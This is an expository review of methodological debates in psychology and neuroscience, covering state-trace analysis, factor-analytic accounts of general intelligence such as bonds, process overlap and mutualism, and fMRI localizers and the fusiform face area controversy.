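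His most technical objection is to the assumption that scores are monotonic. In the generalized context model, a person classifies a new item by comparing it with remembered examples, and the parameter w is the share of attention given to stripe width. If only width matters, accuracy rises as w goes from 0 to 1. If width and tilt matter equally, accuracy rises until w is 0.5 and then falls. Changing w alone therefore makes the points rise and then fall, so a researcher who assumed monotonic scores would wrongly infer a second latent variable.

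Supporters reply that assuming that scores are monotonic is much safer than assuming that they rise in proportion to what they measure. They add that nobody could interpret memory experiments if a better memory were as likely to lower a test score as to raise it. This defence is stronger for memory than for attention, since attending more to one feature usually means attending less to another.

### Parameters are not systems

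Ashby and Bamber (2022) argue in *State trace analysis* that the method can reveal how many parameters vary across the tasks and conditions, but not how many systems those parameters belong to. Dunn and his colleagues had already conceded much of this. As Ashby notes, they called finding the number of systems "an impossible task" for any statistical procedure, because psychologists have no agreed definition of a system.

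Ashby and Bamber illustrate the problem with a cannon. A researcher varies the powder, the weight of the ball and the angle of the barrel, and measures how high the ball goes, how long it stays in the air and how far it travels. If the ball leaves with horizontal speed u and vertical speed v, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then

height = v²/2g, time = 2v/g and distance = 2uv/g.

Two parameters therefore explain all three measurements. People who agree about the equations and the measurements might still count the processes differently. One person might call the ball's flight a single process, because Newton's laws explain all of it. Another might count two, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third might also count two, but divide the flight into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not.

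To go beyond this example, Ashby and Bamber define a single system as one in which any small change to a parameter that alters performance on one task also alters performance on the other. They then prove that state-trace plots can hardly ever separate single systems from multiple ones. Suppose that each task has its own system, and that the scores are A = 0.8 and B = 0.6. One can describe the same scores by their sum, p = 1.4, and their difference, q = 0.2:

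A = (p + q)/2 and B = (p − q)/2.

Changing either p or q now alters both scores, so the new description meets the definition of a single system. It also produces exactly the same plot, so if the plot is the only evidence, the number of systems depends on which description is chosen.

The exception is a plot with a perfectly horizontal or vertical stretch, where one score changes while the other stays exactly the same. A single system cannot produce this under Ashby and Bamber's definition. But experiments cannot easily distinguish an effect of exactly zero from a tiny one, so the exception has little practical use.

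Ashby and Bamber also correct the claim that dissociations "disappear" under state-trace analysis. If a manipulation lowers one score and leaves the other unchanged, the two points can lie on a monotonic curve, so such a curve is not evidence against the dissociation. Only a double dissociation, in which one score rises and the other falls, rules out a rising curve. Most of the category-learning results that Stephens and colleagues reanalysed were single dissociations. They should therefore have concluded that those dissociations are real effects that one latent variable could explain.

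A simulation by Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, shows why a second curve does not establish a second system. They trained simple recurrent networks, which keep a copy of their previous internal activity and use it as part of their next input, to predict which of two locations would come next in a sequence. In one version of the task, the third location in each group of three always matched the first, and in another it always differed. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change after each error, was 0.15 for 128 networks and 0.4 for another 128. The networks' design was otherwise the same.

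Yeates and colleagues plotted how well the networks had learned one version of the task against how well they had learned the other, at seven points in training. They expected a higher learning rate to move the networks along the same curve faster, but the two rates gave separate curves because the higher rate helped more with the "match" version. When they repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no recurrence and only one layer of adjustable weights, both rates gave the same curve.

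To check what they saw on the plots, they fitted a straight line and tested whether adding the learning rate improved the fit. Adding it raised the variance explained from 94.6 to 98.1 per cent for the recurrent network, but made no significant difference for the simpler network. This test is not ideal because it relies on an assumption that state-trace analysis was meant to avoid. Points from a single bent curve could fit a straight line badly enough to make the learning rate seem important. But the separation was also clear on the plot.

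Yeates and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network contains several processes within one system. The experiment varied both the amount of training and the learning rate. In the simpler network, a higher learning rate seems to have much the same effect as extra training, so the two amount to one varying quantity. In the recurrent network, a higher rate also changes how well the network learns one version relative to the other. A researcher could correctly infer from the plot that two quantities vary, but would be wrong to infer that there are two separate learning systems.

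## Mental abilities derived from correlated test scores

Ashby and Bamber redescribed two separate systems by their sum and difference, and the new description fitted the scores just as well. Intelligence researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. They give many tests to many people and try to explain the pattern of scores by a few underlying abilities, but several different sets of abilities can explain the same pattern equally well.

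### Factor analysis and rotation

The usual method, factor analysis, starts from correlations, which measure on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

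Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few latent variables, or factors, plus a remainder that belongs to that test alone. With two factors, F and G,

score = aF + bG + remainder.

Scores and factors are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the factors and remainders are all uncorrelated, two tests with weights (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) should have a correlation of a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. A program searches for the weights that bring these predicted correlations as close as possible to the observed ones.

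Suppose a researcher uses two verbal tests and two spatial tests. The correlation is 0.65 between tests of the same type and 0.33 between tests of different types. Both of these sets of weights reproduce the correlations:

| | General ability | Contrast | Verbal ability | Spatial ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Each spatial test | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

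On the left, a general ability helps equally with all four tests, and the contrast measures how much better a person is with words than with shapes. The predicted correlation between the two verbal tests is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65, and between a verbal and a spatial test it is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.33. On the right, there are separate verbal and spatial abilities, each of which helps a little with the other type of test, and no general ability. The predicted correlations are again 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.65 and 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.33.

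If each test is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two weights, rotating the axes by 45 degrees converts one description into the other. A verbal test's new weights are (0.7 + 0.4)/√2 and (0.7 − 0.4)/√2. Rotation changes the weights but leaves the points where they are relative to one another, so the predicted correlations stay the same. Any other angle would fit equally well. The correlations in this example show that two latent variables are enough, but which two to use is a choice of description.

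Spearman favoured a general factor, g, and suggested that it reflected a kind of mental energy. Louis Thurstone rejected g and proposed seven separate abilities. He preferred rotations in which each test depends heavily on few factors and little on the rest, as in the right-hand side of the table.

Thurstone's kind of description becomes even simpler if the abilities are allowed to correlate. The verbal tests can then have zero weight on spatial ability, and the spatial tests zero weight on verbal ability. Each test needs a weight of 0.81 on its own ability, and the two abilities must have a correlation of 0.51. One possible explanation for this correlation is a higher-level general factor, g. According to *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, Thurstone himself later accepted g in this position.

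Researchers now often decide in advance which tests depend on which factors. This can make the weights identifiable, but a good fit does not prove that the decisions were right, because different decisions might have fitted equally well.

### A general factor without a general ability

Even if everyone agreed to describe the scores with a general factor, that factor might not come from a general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind has many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. For example, if there are 100 bonds and each test score is the total strength of 60 chosen at random, two tests will share 36 bonds on average, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. A single factor on which every test has a weight of 0.77 would predict the same correlation. Yet with 20 tests, it is very unlikely that even one bond contributes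 to all of them.

Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) note in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's bonds model and Spearman's model are "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about the brain. In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) points out that Thomson did not claim to describe how the mind physically works, and argues that the bonds merely restate Spearman's ideas from another starting point. But if the two models are restatements of each other, the correlations give no reason to believe in one general ability rather than many bonds.

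In Thomson's view, the positive manifold results from the difficulty of making a pure test, and the correlations would disappear if each test measured only what its designer intended. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) therefore calls the positive manifold in this model "essentially a measurement artifact".

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, even though such tests should draw on few bonds. They also argued that losing shared bonds should impair many abilities, but brain damage sometimes impairs only one. The second objection is weaker if some bonds serve only one kind of task, because an injury could then destroy those bonds and spare the others.

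*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) proposes that a test item draws on processes specific to its subject matter, such as spatial ones, and on executive processes, which control attention and serve many subjects. A person has to succeed at both parts to get the item right. If her chance is 0.9 on the spatial part and 0.3 on the executive part, she will get the item right 27 per cent of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 30 per cent. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on many tests, although no single process is necessary for every item.

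Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, tested whether this would produce a general factor. They simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes: 50 verbal, 50 spatial, 50 for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and 50 executive. Each verbal or spatial test item drew on about 14 processes of its own kind and six executive ones, while each reasoning item drew on about six reasoning processes and 14 executive ones. A model with a general factor above verbal, spatial and reasoning abilities fitted the scores well, although the simulation contained no general ability.

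### Abilities that help each other grow

Another explanation is that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other develop. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism and borrow their equation from models of species that benefit one another:

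dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the level of process i, aᵢ its growth rate and Kᵢ the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i, and the sum runs over all the other processes. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each process ends at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

The main simulation has 16 processes, and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.05. Solving the equations gives xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2T)/1.05, where T is the sum of a person's 16 limits. The limits are unrelated to one another, but T contributes to every process. If the limits vary equally, the correlation between any two processes is 0.51.

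Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose mental abilities helped one another grow. The correlations between abilities were close to 0.5, and a model with one factor fitted them well. Without the mutual help, the correlations were close to zero and the analysis found no factor, so the factor did not come from the analysis itself. They also ran a version without mutual help in which the limits on each ability's growth correlated at 0.5, as they might if one biological resource set them all. The results looked almost the same as with mutual help.

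T predicts how well a person does overall, but it is not a general ability in Spearman's sense. One person's T may be high because of an excellent memory and another's because of a gift for language.

In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues divided the processes into four groups, with Mᵢⱼ at 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Factor analysis produced four correlated factors, and a general factor could explain their correlations. The table of Mᵢⱼ values looks much like Simon's table of heat flows, with large numbers in blocks along the diagonal. In this case the four factors correspond to real groups in the system, but the general factor corresponds only to the weak links between those groups.

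### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Correlations from a single round of testing are of limited use for distinguishing mutualism from a common factor. A mutualism model in which all processes help each other equally predicts exactly the same correlations as a model with one factor and equal weights. Some other mutualism models, such as one in which the processes help each other in a circle, match no factor model, but researchers do not know in advance which version to test.

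Following people over time is more informative. Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than either g or investment theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but not the reverse.

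*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the finding in 227 children aged six to eight. Its simulations showed that if a rival theory had been true, a data set of this size would almost always have supported it. Few of the methods discussed so far have passed a check like this.

These studies are good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning develop together in the way mutualism predicts. They are weaker evidence that mutualism produces most of the positive manifold, because they cover only two abilities. An unmeasured factor, such as how much people read, might also contribute to improvement in both. Gilles Gignac has argued that the general factor is already stable at about age three, whereas mutualism seems to predict that it strengthens during childhood. Van der Maas and a colleague reply that his main premise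 is wrong.

Training experiments could test the theories more directly. If people practised only memory tasks, mutualism predicts that the abilities memory supports would gradually improve too. Thomson's theory predicts that scores would rise on any test that uses the same bonds, as soon as those bonds improve. If a general ability causes the correlations, practice should raise other scores only if it improves that ability. Gains in one ability often have only weak effects on others, and mainly on closely related ones. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) respond that a few weak links are enough to produce the positive manifold. This response reconciles mutualism with the evidence but makes it harder to refute.

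### Whether executive functions form one ability or several

Process overlap theory makes a more specific prediction about executive functions, the abilities that control other mental processes. In an influential model, Akira Miyake and his colleagues distinguish three: inhibition (holding back a habitual response), shifting between tasks, and updating the contents of working memory. They call the model "unity and diversity" because the three are distinct but share a common factor. Randall Engle's group instead treats attention control as one broad ability.

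If g results from many independent executive processes, good measures of inhibition, shifting and updating should each explain a different part of it. In Conway and colleagues' simulation, each explained about 16 per cent of the variance in g. When they reanalysed real data from three studies, with 243, 234 and 945 participants, only one executive function explained variance that the others did not. They attribute this largely to problems with the earlier studies. They may be right, but unless better measures give a different result, the prediction has failed.

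Inhibition is especially hard to measure. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word "red" is in blue ink than when it is in red ink, and researchers often use the difference in response times to measure inhibition. Such differences can be quite unreliable, which means that chance accounts for much of the variation between people.

Low reliability weakens correlations. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then

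observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂).

If two inhibition tasks measured exactly the same ability but each had a reliability of 0.4, their scores would correlate at only 0.4. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.2, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the tasks have little in common.

*A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (Robison, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing dispute about tests of attention control. Alodie Rey-Mermet and others argue that the tests have nothing in common that would make attention control a useful concept. Christoph Löffler and colleagues think the tests share only processing speed. Nash Unsworth and colleagues reanalysed several decades of data and found a coherent attention factor.

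To get better measures, Robison and colleagues avoided scores based on differences in response time. They gave 24 tasks to 255 students and repeated them two weeks later, which produced 48 measures. Six of the tasks measured attention control. Three of these were older, and three were newer ones based on the Stroop and similar tasks. At the first attempt, the older and newer attention factors correlated at 0.80. The newer factor correlated even more strongly with processing speed, at 0.90.

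The older and newer attention tasks clearly needed separate factors. In the first attempt, one factor was enough for the newer attention tasks and the speed tasks together. In the second attempt, a significance test favoured two factors, but another statistical comparison did not clearly favour one or two. "Attention control" therefore seems to cover at least two somewhat different things, one of which is hard to distinguish from speed.

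### How much of a score reflects an ability

Robison and colleagues also estimated where the differences between people's scores came from. On average, 46 per cent of the variance reflected stable traits that a task shared with other tasks meant to measure the same ability. Another 18 per cent reflected stable influences specific to one task, such as a strategy that works only on that task. Only 3 per cent reflected the person's state on the day, such as tiredness, and 32 per cent was error.

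Individual tasks differ widely from the averages. In a simple test of how fast people choose a response, only about 26 per cent of the variance came from the trait of processing speed, while about 55 per cent was specific to the test. Used alone, that test would mostly measure something other than processing speed.

The 46 per cent may also be too high as an estimate of ability. For instance, all three tests of long-term memory used lists of words, and in all three tests of short-term memory people had to notice changes in a display. Skill at either kind of test would therefore look like part of the ability being measured. Robison and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

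The same eight factors fitted both attempts, with about the same weights and correlations, which is evidence that the pattern is not just noise. But if the correlations are stable, any rotation of the factors will be stable too, so the match is not evidence that these eight factors are the right ones.

### When questions on one scale disagree

Factor analysis can also group different things together. Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, gives the example of travel. Journeys over longer distances usually take more time, so a factor analysis would combine distance and time into one factor. A traffic jam shows they are different, because it increases the time without changing the distance.

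Titz applied state-trace analysis, which looks for such reversals, to a questionnaire about the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The questionnaire has 24 statements for each trait, and about 618,000 people had rated how well the statements described them. Titz argues that if one latent variable lies behind each trait, people who score higher on one of that trait's statements should never score lower on average on another. He made 2,760 comparisons and found 267 significant violations of this prediction, far more than chance would produce.

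Some of the clearest examples involved modesty, which the questionnaire treats as part of agreeableness. People who agreed with "I think highly of myself" were scored as less modest, but they tended to trust other people more, and trust is also supposed to be part of agreeableness. This statement and a nearly identical one had the highest weights on modesty, 0.87 and 0.92, so a factor analyst would have had little reason to remove them. When Titz removed them, modesty's weight on agreeableness rose from 0.14 to 0.73.

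Another statement, "I put little time and effort into my work", conflicted with all 23 other statements about conscientiousness. People who strongly agreed with it scored as more conscientious on the others than people who merely agreed. Titz concludes that a single latent variable cannot explain this.

That does not follow, because people's answers contain mistakes. Suppose answers run from 1 to 5, with 5 the most conscientious. Everyone careless about work chooses 2. Of the conscientious people, 80 per cent choose 5, but 20 per cent misread the statement and choose 1. The average answer still rises with conscientiousness, from 2 to 4.2. But everyone who chose 1 is conscientious, so they will score higher on the other statements than the people who chose 2, and the violation occurs even though there is only one trait.

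Titz has therefore found a faulty statement, but not necessarily a second trait. His case about modesty is stronger because trust moves in the wrong direction over most of that scale, and a few misreadings could hardly explain this.

### What it means for a latent variable to be real

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues have asked what someone must accept to treat a latent variable as real. According to a 2017 article by van der Maas and colleagues, they hold that a test measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the results. Thermometers meet this condition because differences in temperature change their readings. An economic index rises when the companies it summarises do well, but it does not cause their success.

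Someone who thinks g is real in this sense must hold that people differ in g whether or not anyone tests them, and that these differences cause some people to get higher scores than others. She must also hold that one rotation of the factors is correct, even though others fit the scores equally well. Evidence for these claims has to come from something other than the correlations, such as finding what g is in the brain and showing that changing it changes scores on many tests. Researchers still disagree about what g is after a century of work.

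*What Is IQ?* offers a less demanding interpretation, in which IQ is more like the economic index. On this view, an IQ score can be a useful summary of real processes even if no general intelligence causes them to work well or badly.

Even if g were a real cause, it would not have to be a module. In a fleet of cars that differ mainly in age, the older cars would accelerate, brake and corner less well, so a factor analysis of their performance would find a general factor. Age would be the real cause of that factor, but age is not a part of any car. Factor analysis can also miss parts that every car has. If all the fuel pumps work equally well, they cause no differences in performance, although none of the cars would run without one.

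## Specialised brain regions and the scans that find them

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for a specialised part in a single person by comparing how her brain responds to two tasks, whereas factor analysis depends on differences between people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in the blood, which rises in a patch of brain a few seconds after its cells become more active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, often about 3 millimetres across. The signal from each voxel is an average over at least hundreds of thousands of cells.

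### From a contrast to a region

Suppose a voxel's signal rises by 1.8 per cent when a person looks at faces and by 0.9 per cent when she looks at objects. The difference, 0.9, is called a contrast. Subtracting one condition from the other should remove whatever they share, such as looking at a screen, and leave what is specific to faces. The researcher then checks whether chance could explain the difference, keeps only the voxels that pass a threshold, and treats a cluster of neighbouring ones as a region. In group studies, researchers usually adjust each brain to match a standard one and average the differences at each position.

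The regions a scan identifies depend on which images are compared. In *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997) showed people faces mixed with images that did not depict objects, and the faces activated large areas on both sides of the brain. When the faces were mixed with images of objects, they activated only a small region on the right. Flowers also activated both sides when mixed with non-object images, but they produced no activation when mixed with objects. A researcher who had tried only the first comparison might have reported large face and flower regions in much the same place.

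The regions a scan finds also depend on the statistical threshold. *Introducing Alternative-Based Thresholding for Defining Functional Regions of Interest in fMRI* notes that a scan can involve separate tests in over 100,000 voxels. If faces had no special effect anywhere and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 5,000 voxels would pass by chance. A stricter threshold removes most false alarms but also misses some real responses. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) reports that 49 per cent of 1,705 imaging articles in one database gave only results that were not corrected for the number of tests.

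A threshold also gives a region a sharp edge on the scan image that it may not have in the brain. A voxel just below the threshold may respond almost as strongly as one just above it. Saxe and colleagues reply that a region can be real without having an exact border, as Mount Fuji is.

### The functional localizer

People's brains differ in shape and in where their functional regions lie, so the same position in two brains often does different jobs, even after the scans are aligned. This is a problem for averaging over a group, which assumes that the same position does the same job in everyone. A functional localizer avoids the problem by using one contrast between conditions to find the region separately in each person, then measuring that region's response to other conditions.

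Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) used this method to find the fusiform face area, as reported in *The Fusiform Face Area*. In 12 of 15 people, part of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to assorted objects. The researchers marked this area in each person and then tested it further. In five people, it responded more to faces than to houses and more to intact faces than to scrambled ones. In another five, it responded more to faces than to hands. Twenty years later, in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) thought that a group analysis would probably have missed the area.

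The procedure has since become routine. *No Evidence for Automatic Remapping of Stimulus Features or Location* reports an experiment in which participants saw 20 blocks of faces and houses, with 24 pictures per block and half a second per picture. Voxels on the fusiform gyrus that responded more to faces than to houses were labelled the face area. The opposite contrast identified the place area, a nearby region that responds to scenes. Kanwisher and colleagues had compared faces with objects, so "fusiform face area" can refer to voxels chosen with somewhat different contrasts.

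A localiser also has to pick out the same voxels each time. *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* (Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues, 2009) tested this in 45 volunteers, using regions that respond to words and to objects. The regions from two scans overlapped most when the threshold was least selective. A strict threshold therefore gives a region that looks more specialised but is harder to find again in a second scan.

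### Finding an effect in noise

Researchers use separate data to find a region and to test it because using the same data for both can produce a false effect. Suppose six voxels respond equally to faces and objects, but the scanner is noisy. The table gives invented values for the measured difference between the two responses.

| Voxel | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 |
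| 3 | +3 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | −3 | +3 |
| 6 | +1 | −2 |

The average difference over all six voxels is zero in both scans. A researcher who looks for a face region in the first scan will choose voxels 1 and 3. If she reports their response in that same scan, the average is +2.5, which looks like a strong preference for faces. In the second scan, the same two voxels average zero. A second scan will not always give exactly zero, but the average is as likely to fall below zero as above it, because the noise that led her to choose these voxels does not repeat.

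The error, known as circular analysis or double dipping, gets worse with more voxels. Among 1,000 voxels of pure noise, the ten with the largest differences will average about 2.6 standard deviations above zero. In a common version, which Saxe and colleagues call "voxel-sniffing," a researcher predicts an effect near a certain place, searches there for the voxel that shows the effect best, and presents that voxel's response as confirmation.

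The same thing can happen without a scanner. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a researcher who groups neurons by how active they were before a treatment. Even if the treatment does nothing, neurons that happened to be quiet will tend to be more active the next time, and those that happened to be very active will tend to be less so. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) study a similar problem in recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity, where researchers choose which stretch of time to analyse after seeing the data.

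Researchers can remove this bias by testing the region on data they did not use to choose its voxels, but this does not correct a poor contrast between conditions. If people pay more attention to faces than to objects in both scans, a region that responds to attention will respond more to faces both times, and the researcher may still call it a face region.

### Whether localizers build in the division they report

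In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published an exchange about localizers. Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006), in *A critique of functional localizers*, argued that a localizer is often part of a larger experiment with some of the conditions missing. Imagine showing people faces and objects while they either memorise the pictures or just look at them. That makes four conditions, and an experiment that includes them all has a factorial design. Suppose a region responds as follows:

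| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Just looking | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A localizer that uses only the memory task would show that the region responds twice as strongly to faces, but not that most of this preference disappears when people just look. In *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, their reply to Saxe and colleagues, Friston and Henson (2006) say that using separate localizers means assuming that a region's preferences do not depend on context.

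Critics also call the method circular. A researcher who picks voxels because they respond more to faces than to other things, and then reports that they do, has learned little about how the brain is organised. She cannot say that only this region responds this way unless she looks elsewhere, and faces also activate other areas in the occipital and temporal lobes. She also would not notice if some people used one region for a task and others used a different one, because she would give both regions the same name.

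Saxe and colleagues answer that the second set of data can surprise the researcher. Russell Epstein and Kanwisher, for example, found the place area by comparing responses to scenes, including furnished rooms, with responses to faces and single objects. They then tested it with furnished rooms, empty rooms, and the furniture rearranged without a room. The area responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, which the first comparison did not guarantee, so its response depended on the layout of the room rather than the number of objects. In other work, Kanwisher and a colleague used localizers to find regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, discovered that these responded in many kinds of task, and argued against treating them as specialised units.

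Saxe and colleagues also recommend comparing several regions and searching the rest of the brain. In one experiment, a region that responds to bodies reacted more to body parts shown as they would look on someone else than as viewers would see their own, while two neighbouring regions did not. A search of the whole brain in 12 people missed the effect because it had to correct for many more tests. Friston and Henson reply that a researcher can restrict the search to a few voxels without averaging them into one region or running a separate scan.

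The two sides' arguments about bias partly concern different measurements. Friston and Henson propose choosing voxels by their preference for faces and then testing another effect, such as that of memorising, in the same data. This is sound in a balanced design, because noise that exaggerates the difference between faces and objects does not systematically change the effect of memorising. Saxe and colleagues are right that the preference for faces itself would still look too large in those data. Researchers need held-out data to measure how strong that preference is.

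The evidence favours the defenders on the main charge, with one qualification. A localizer does not guarantee that a region will turn out to be specialised, because later tests can show that it is not. But the researcher uses the contrast to choose which voxels to group together, and another contrast might divide the same tissue differently. The borders are therefore partly a choice of description, even when the region's response is real. *Location and spatial profile of category-specific regions in human extrastriate cortex* (2006) gives some reason to think that the face area's borders are more than a choice of description, since the preference for faces drops sharply outside them. The drop is less sharp around the body region.

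Localizers are still in use, though Friston and Henson suspected they would disappear as scanners improved. The recent paper *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* presents a way to find many regions in each person, including ones that respond to faces, places, bodies, text and speech.

### Faces, cars and birds

Even researchers who accept that the face area is a region disagree about what it does. It responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, and about equally to human, cat and cartoon faces, although these look very different. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, argue that face perception uses a network it shares with few other functions, if any.

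In *FFA*, Tarr and Gauthier (2000) proposed that the fusiform face area serves expertise, helping people tell apart similar members of any category they know well. Most people are experts on faces, but few can distinguish hundreds of cars or birds. Scans of most volunteers would therefore give the same results whether the area was a face module or an expertise module.

To distinguish between the two accounts, Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues scanned 11 people who knew cars well and 8 who knew birds. They first located each person's face area using faces and objects, then showed pictures of cars and birds. The area responded more to the category in which the person was an expert, as the expertise account predicts. A strict face module should not respond this way.

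One objection is that the scans were too coarse. The face area on the right side had a median size of only six voxels, so a signal from neighbouring tissue could have leaked into it. Vanderbilt University's *Auto experts recognize cars like most people recognize faces* (2012) describes how Gauthier's group later divided car experts' face areas into much smaller volumes. The area still responded to cars, more strongly in people who were better at recognising them. Blurring from outside the area is therefore unlikely to explain the response, although even these volumes contained a great many cells.

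Another explanation is that experts may simply pay more attention to the things they love. A third applies to greebles, the invented creatures that Gauthier's group trained people to recognise. Greebles also came to activate the face area, but they look a little like faces, and *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* examines whether that resemblance explains the result. Resemblance to faces cannot easily explain a difference between car experts and other people looking at the same cars.

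Behavioural evidence for shared processing is mixed. Turning a face upside down makes it unusually hard to recognise, and an early study reported a similar effect in dog experts looking at dogs. *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes that a later attempt to replicate this failed. Overall, the evidence suggests that expertise can change the area's response to objects other than faces, but fMRI has not shown whether the same cells then do the same work for cars and faces.

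### Patterns across many voxels

A region's average response can hide information in the voxels that respond weakly. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless images. They split each person's data into odd and even runs and tested whether a category's response pattern in one half was more like its own pattern in the other half than like another category's. In one person, the two face patterns correlated at 0.81.

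This method picked the right category in 96 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was still 94 per cent after Haxby and colleagues removed every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories in a comparison. Even within the region that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83 per cent, and it was better than chance for every category except shoes. They concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in overlapping patterns over a wide area, and that the face area is part of a larger system for all objects.

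However, a pattern can carry information that the brain does not use. A passer-by can tell from a warm bonnet that someone has just driven the car, but the warmth does not move the car. Haxby and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not settle how brain damage can impair only face recognition.

Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher repeated the analysis in 2002 and drew the opposite conclusion. They took the 30 voxels most selective for each category. The face voxels were better at identifying faces than other things, but the voxels for the other categories, such as shoes, had no such advantage for their own category. Spiridon and Kanwisher saw this as evidence of specialised processing for faces.

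In *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?* (2013), Cowell and Cottrell tested both arguments on artificial networks with no special mechanism for faces. Each network arranges photographs on a square grid of units. For every photograph, the most active unit shifts its weights towards the image, and its neighbours shift theirs by less, so similar images come to activate neighbouring units. Cowell and Cottrell trained 100 networks on six of Haxby's categories and analysed the units as if they were voxels.

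The networks reproduced both results. Removing the units that preferred either category in a comparison left the average accuracy at 85 per cent. With only the 30 units most selective for faces, accuracy was 85 per cent for faces and between 69 and 81 per cent for other things. With the 30 most selective for houses, accuracy was slightly higher for chairs than for houses. A likely reason is that faces look very similar to one another and unlike the other categories, though these results do not prove that the same is true in people.

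This null control shows that Spiridon and Kanwisher's pattern does not establish a special mechanism for processing faces. It does not suggest that the face area is an artifact, because the trained networks typically contain a patch of units that respond most strongly to faces, which a localizer would correctly find. The networks have no separate way of processing faces, and the voxel patterns do not show whether people have one.

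### Recording from the region and disturbing it

Recordings from single cells can show whether a face region mixes face-selective cells with other cells. In 2006 Doris Tsao and her colleagues used fMRI to find a face region in two monkeys and then recorded from cells inside it. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97 per cent preferred faces. At least in monkeys, a region that looks face-selective in a scan can consist almost entirely of face-selective cells. The monkeys were not experts in another category, such as cars, so the result does not show what effect long training with such a category would have.

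Neither scans nor recordings show whether a person needs a face-selective region to see faces. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues tested this in a patient who had electrodes on the surface of his brain because of his epilepsy. When they passed a current through two electrodes over face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus, the faces of people in the room appeared to change shape, but other things he looked at did not change in the same way.

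This is stronger evidence for a face module than a difference in blood flow, because the researchers changed the region's activity and face perception changed with it. However, the evidence comes from one patient, and a current can affect distant areas through the brain's connections. The study also did not test how a car expert sees cars during stimulation. If stimulation also distorted how a bird expert sees birds, that would support the expertise account far more than any scan has.

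### When averaging hides a specialised region

Circular analysis can make a region appear where there is none, and averaging over people can hide a specialised region that exists. For example, two neighbouring patches of brain might handle language and arithmetic, each responding with a strength of 8 to its own task and 0 to the other. If the language patch is in front in half the group and behind in the other half, the group average is 4 for both tasks in both places. A researcher would then report one general-purpose area that nobody in the group has.

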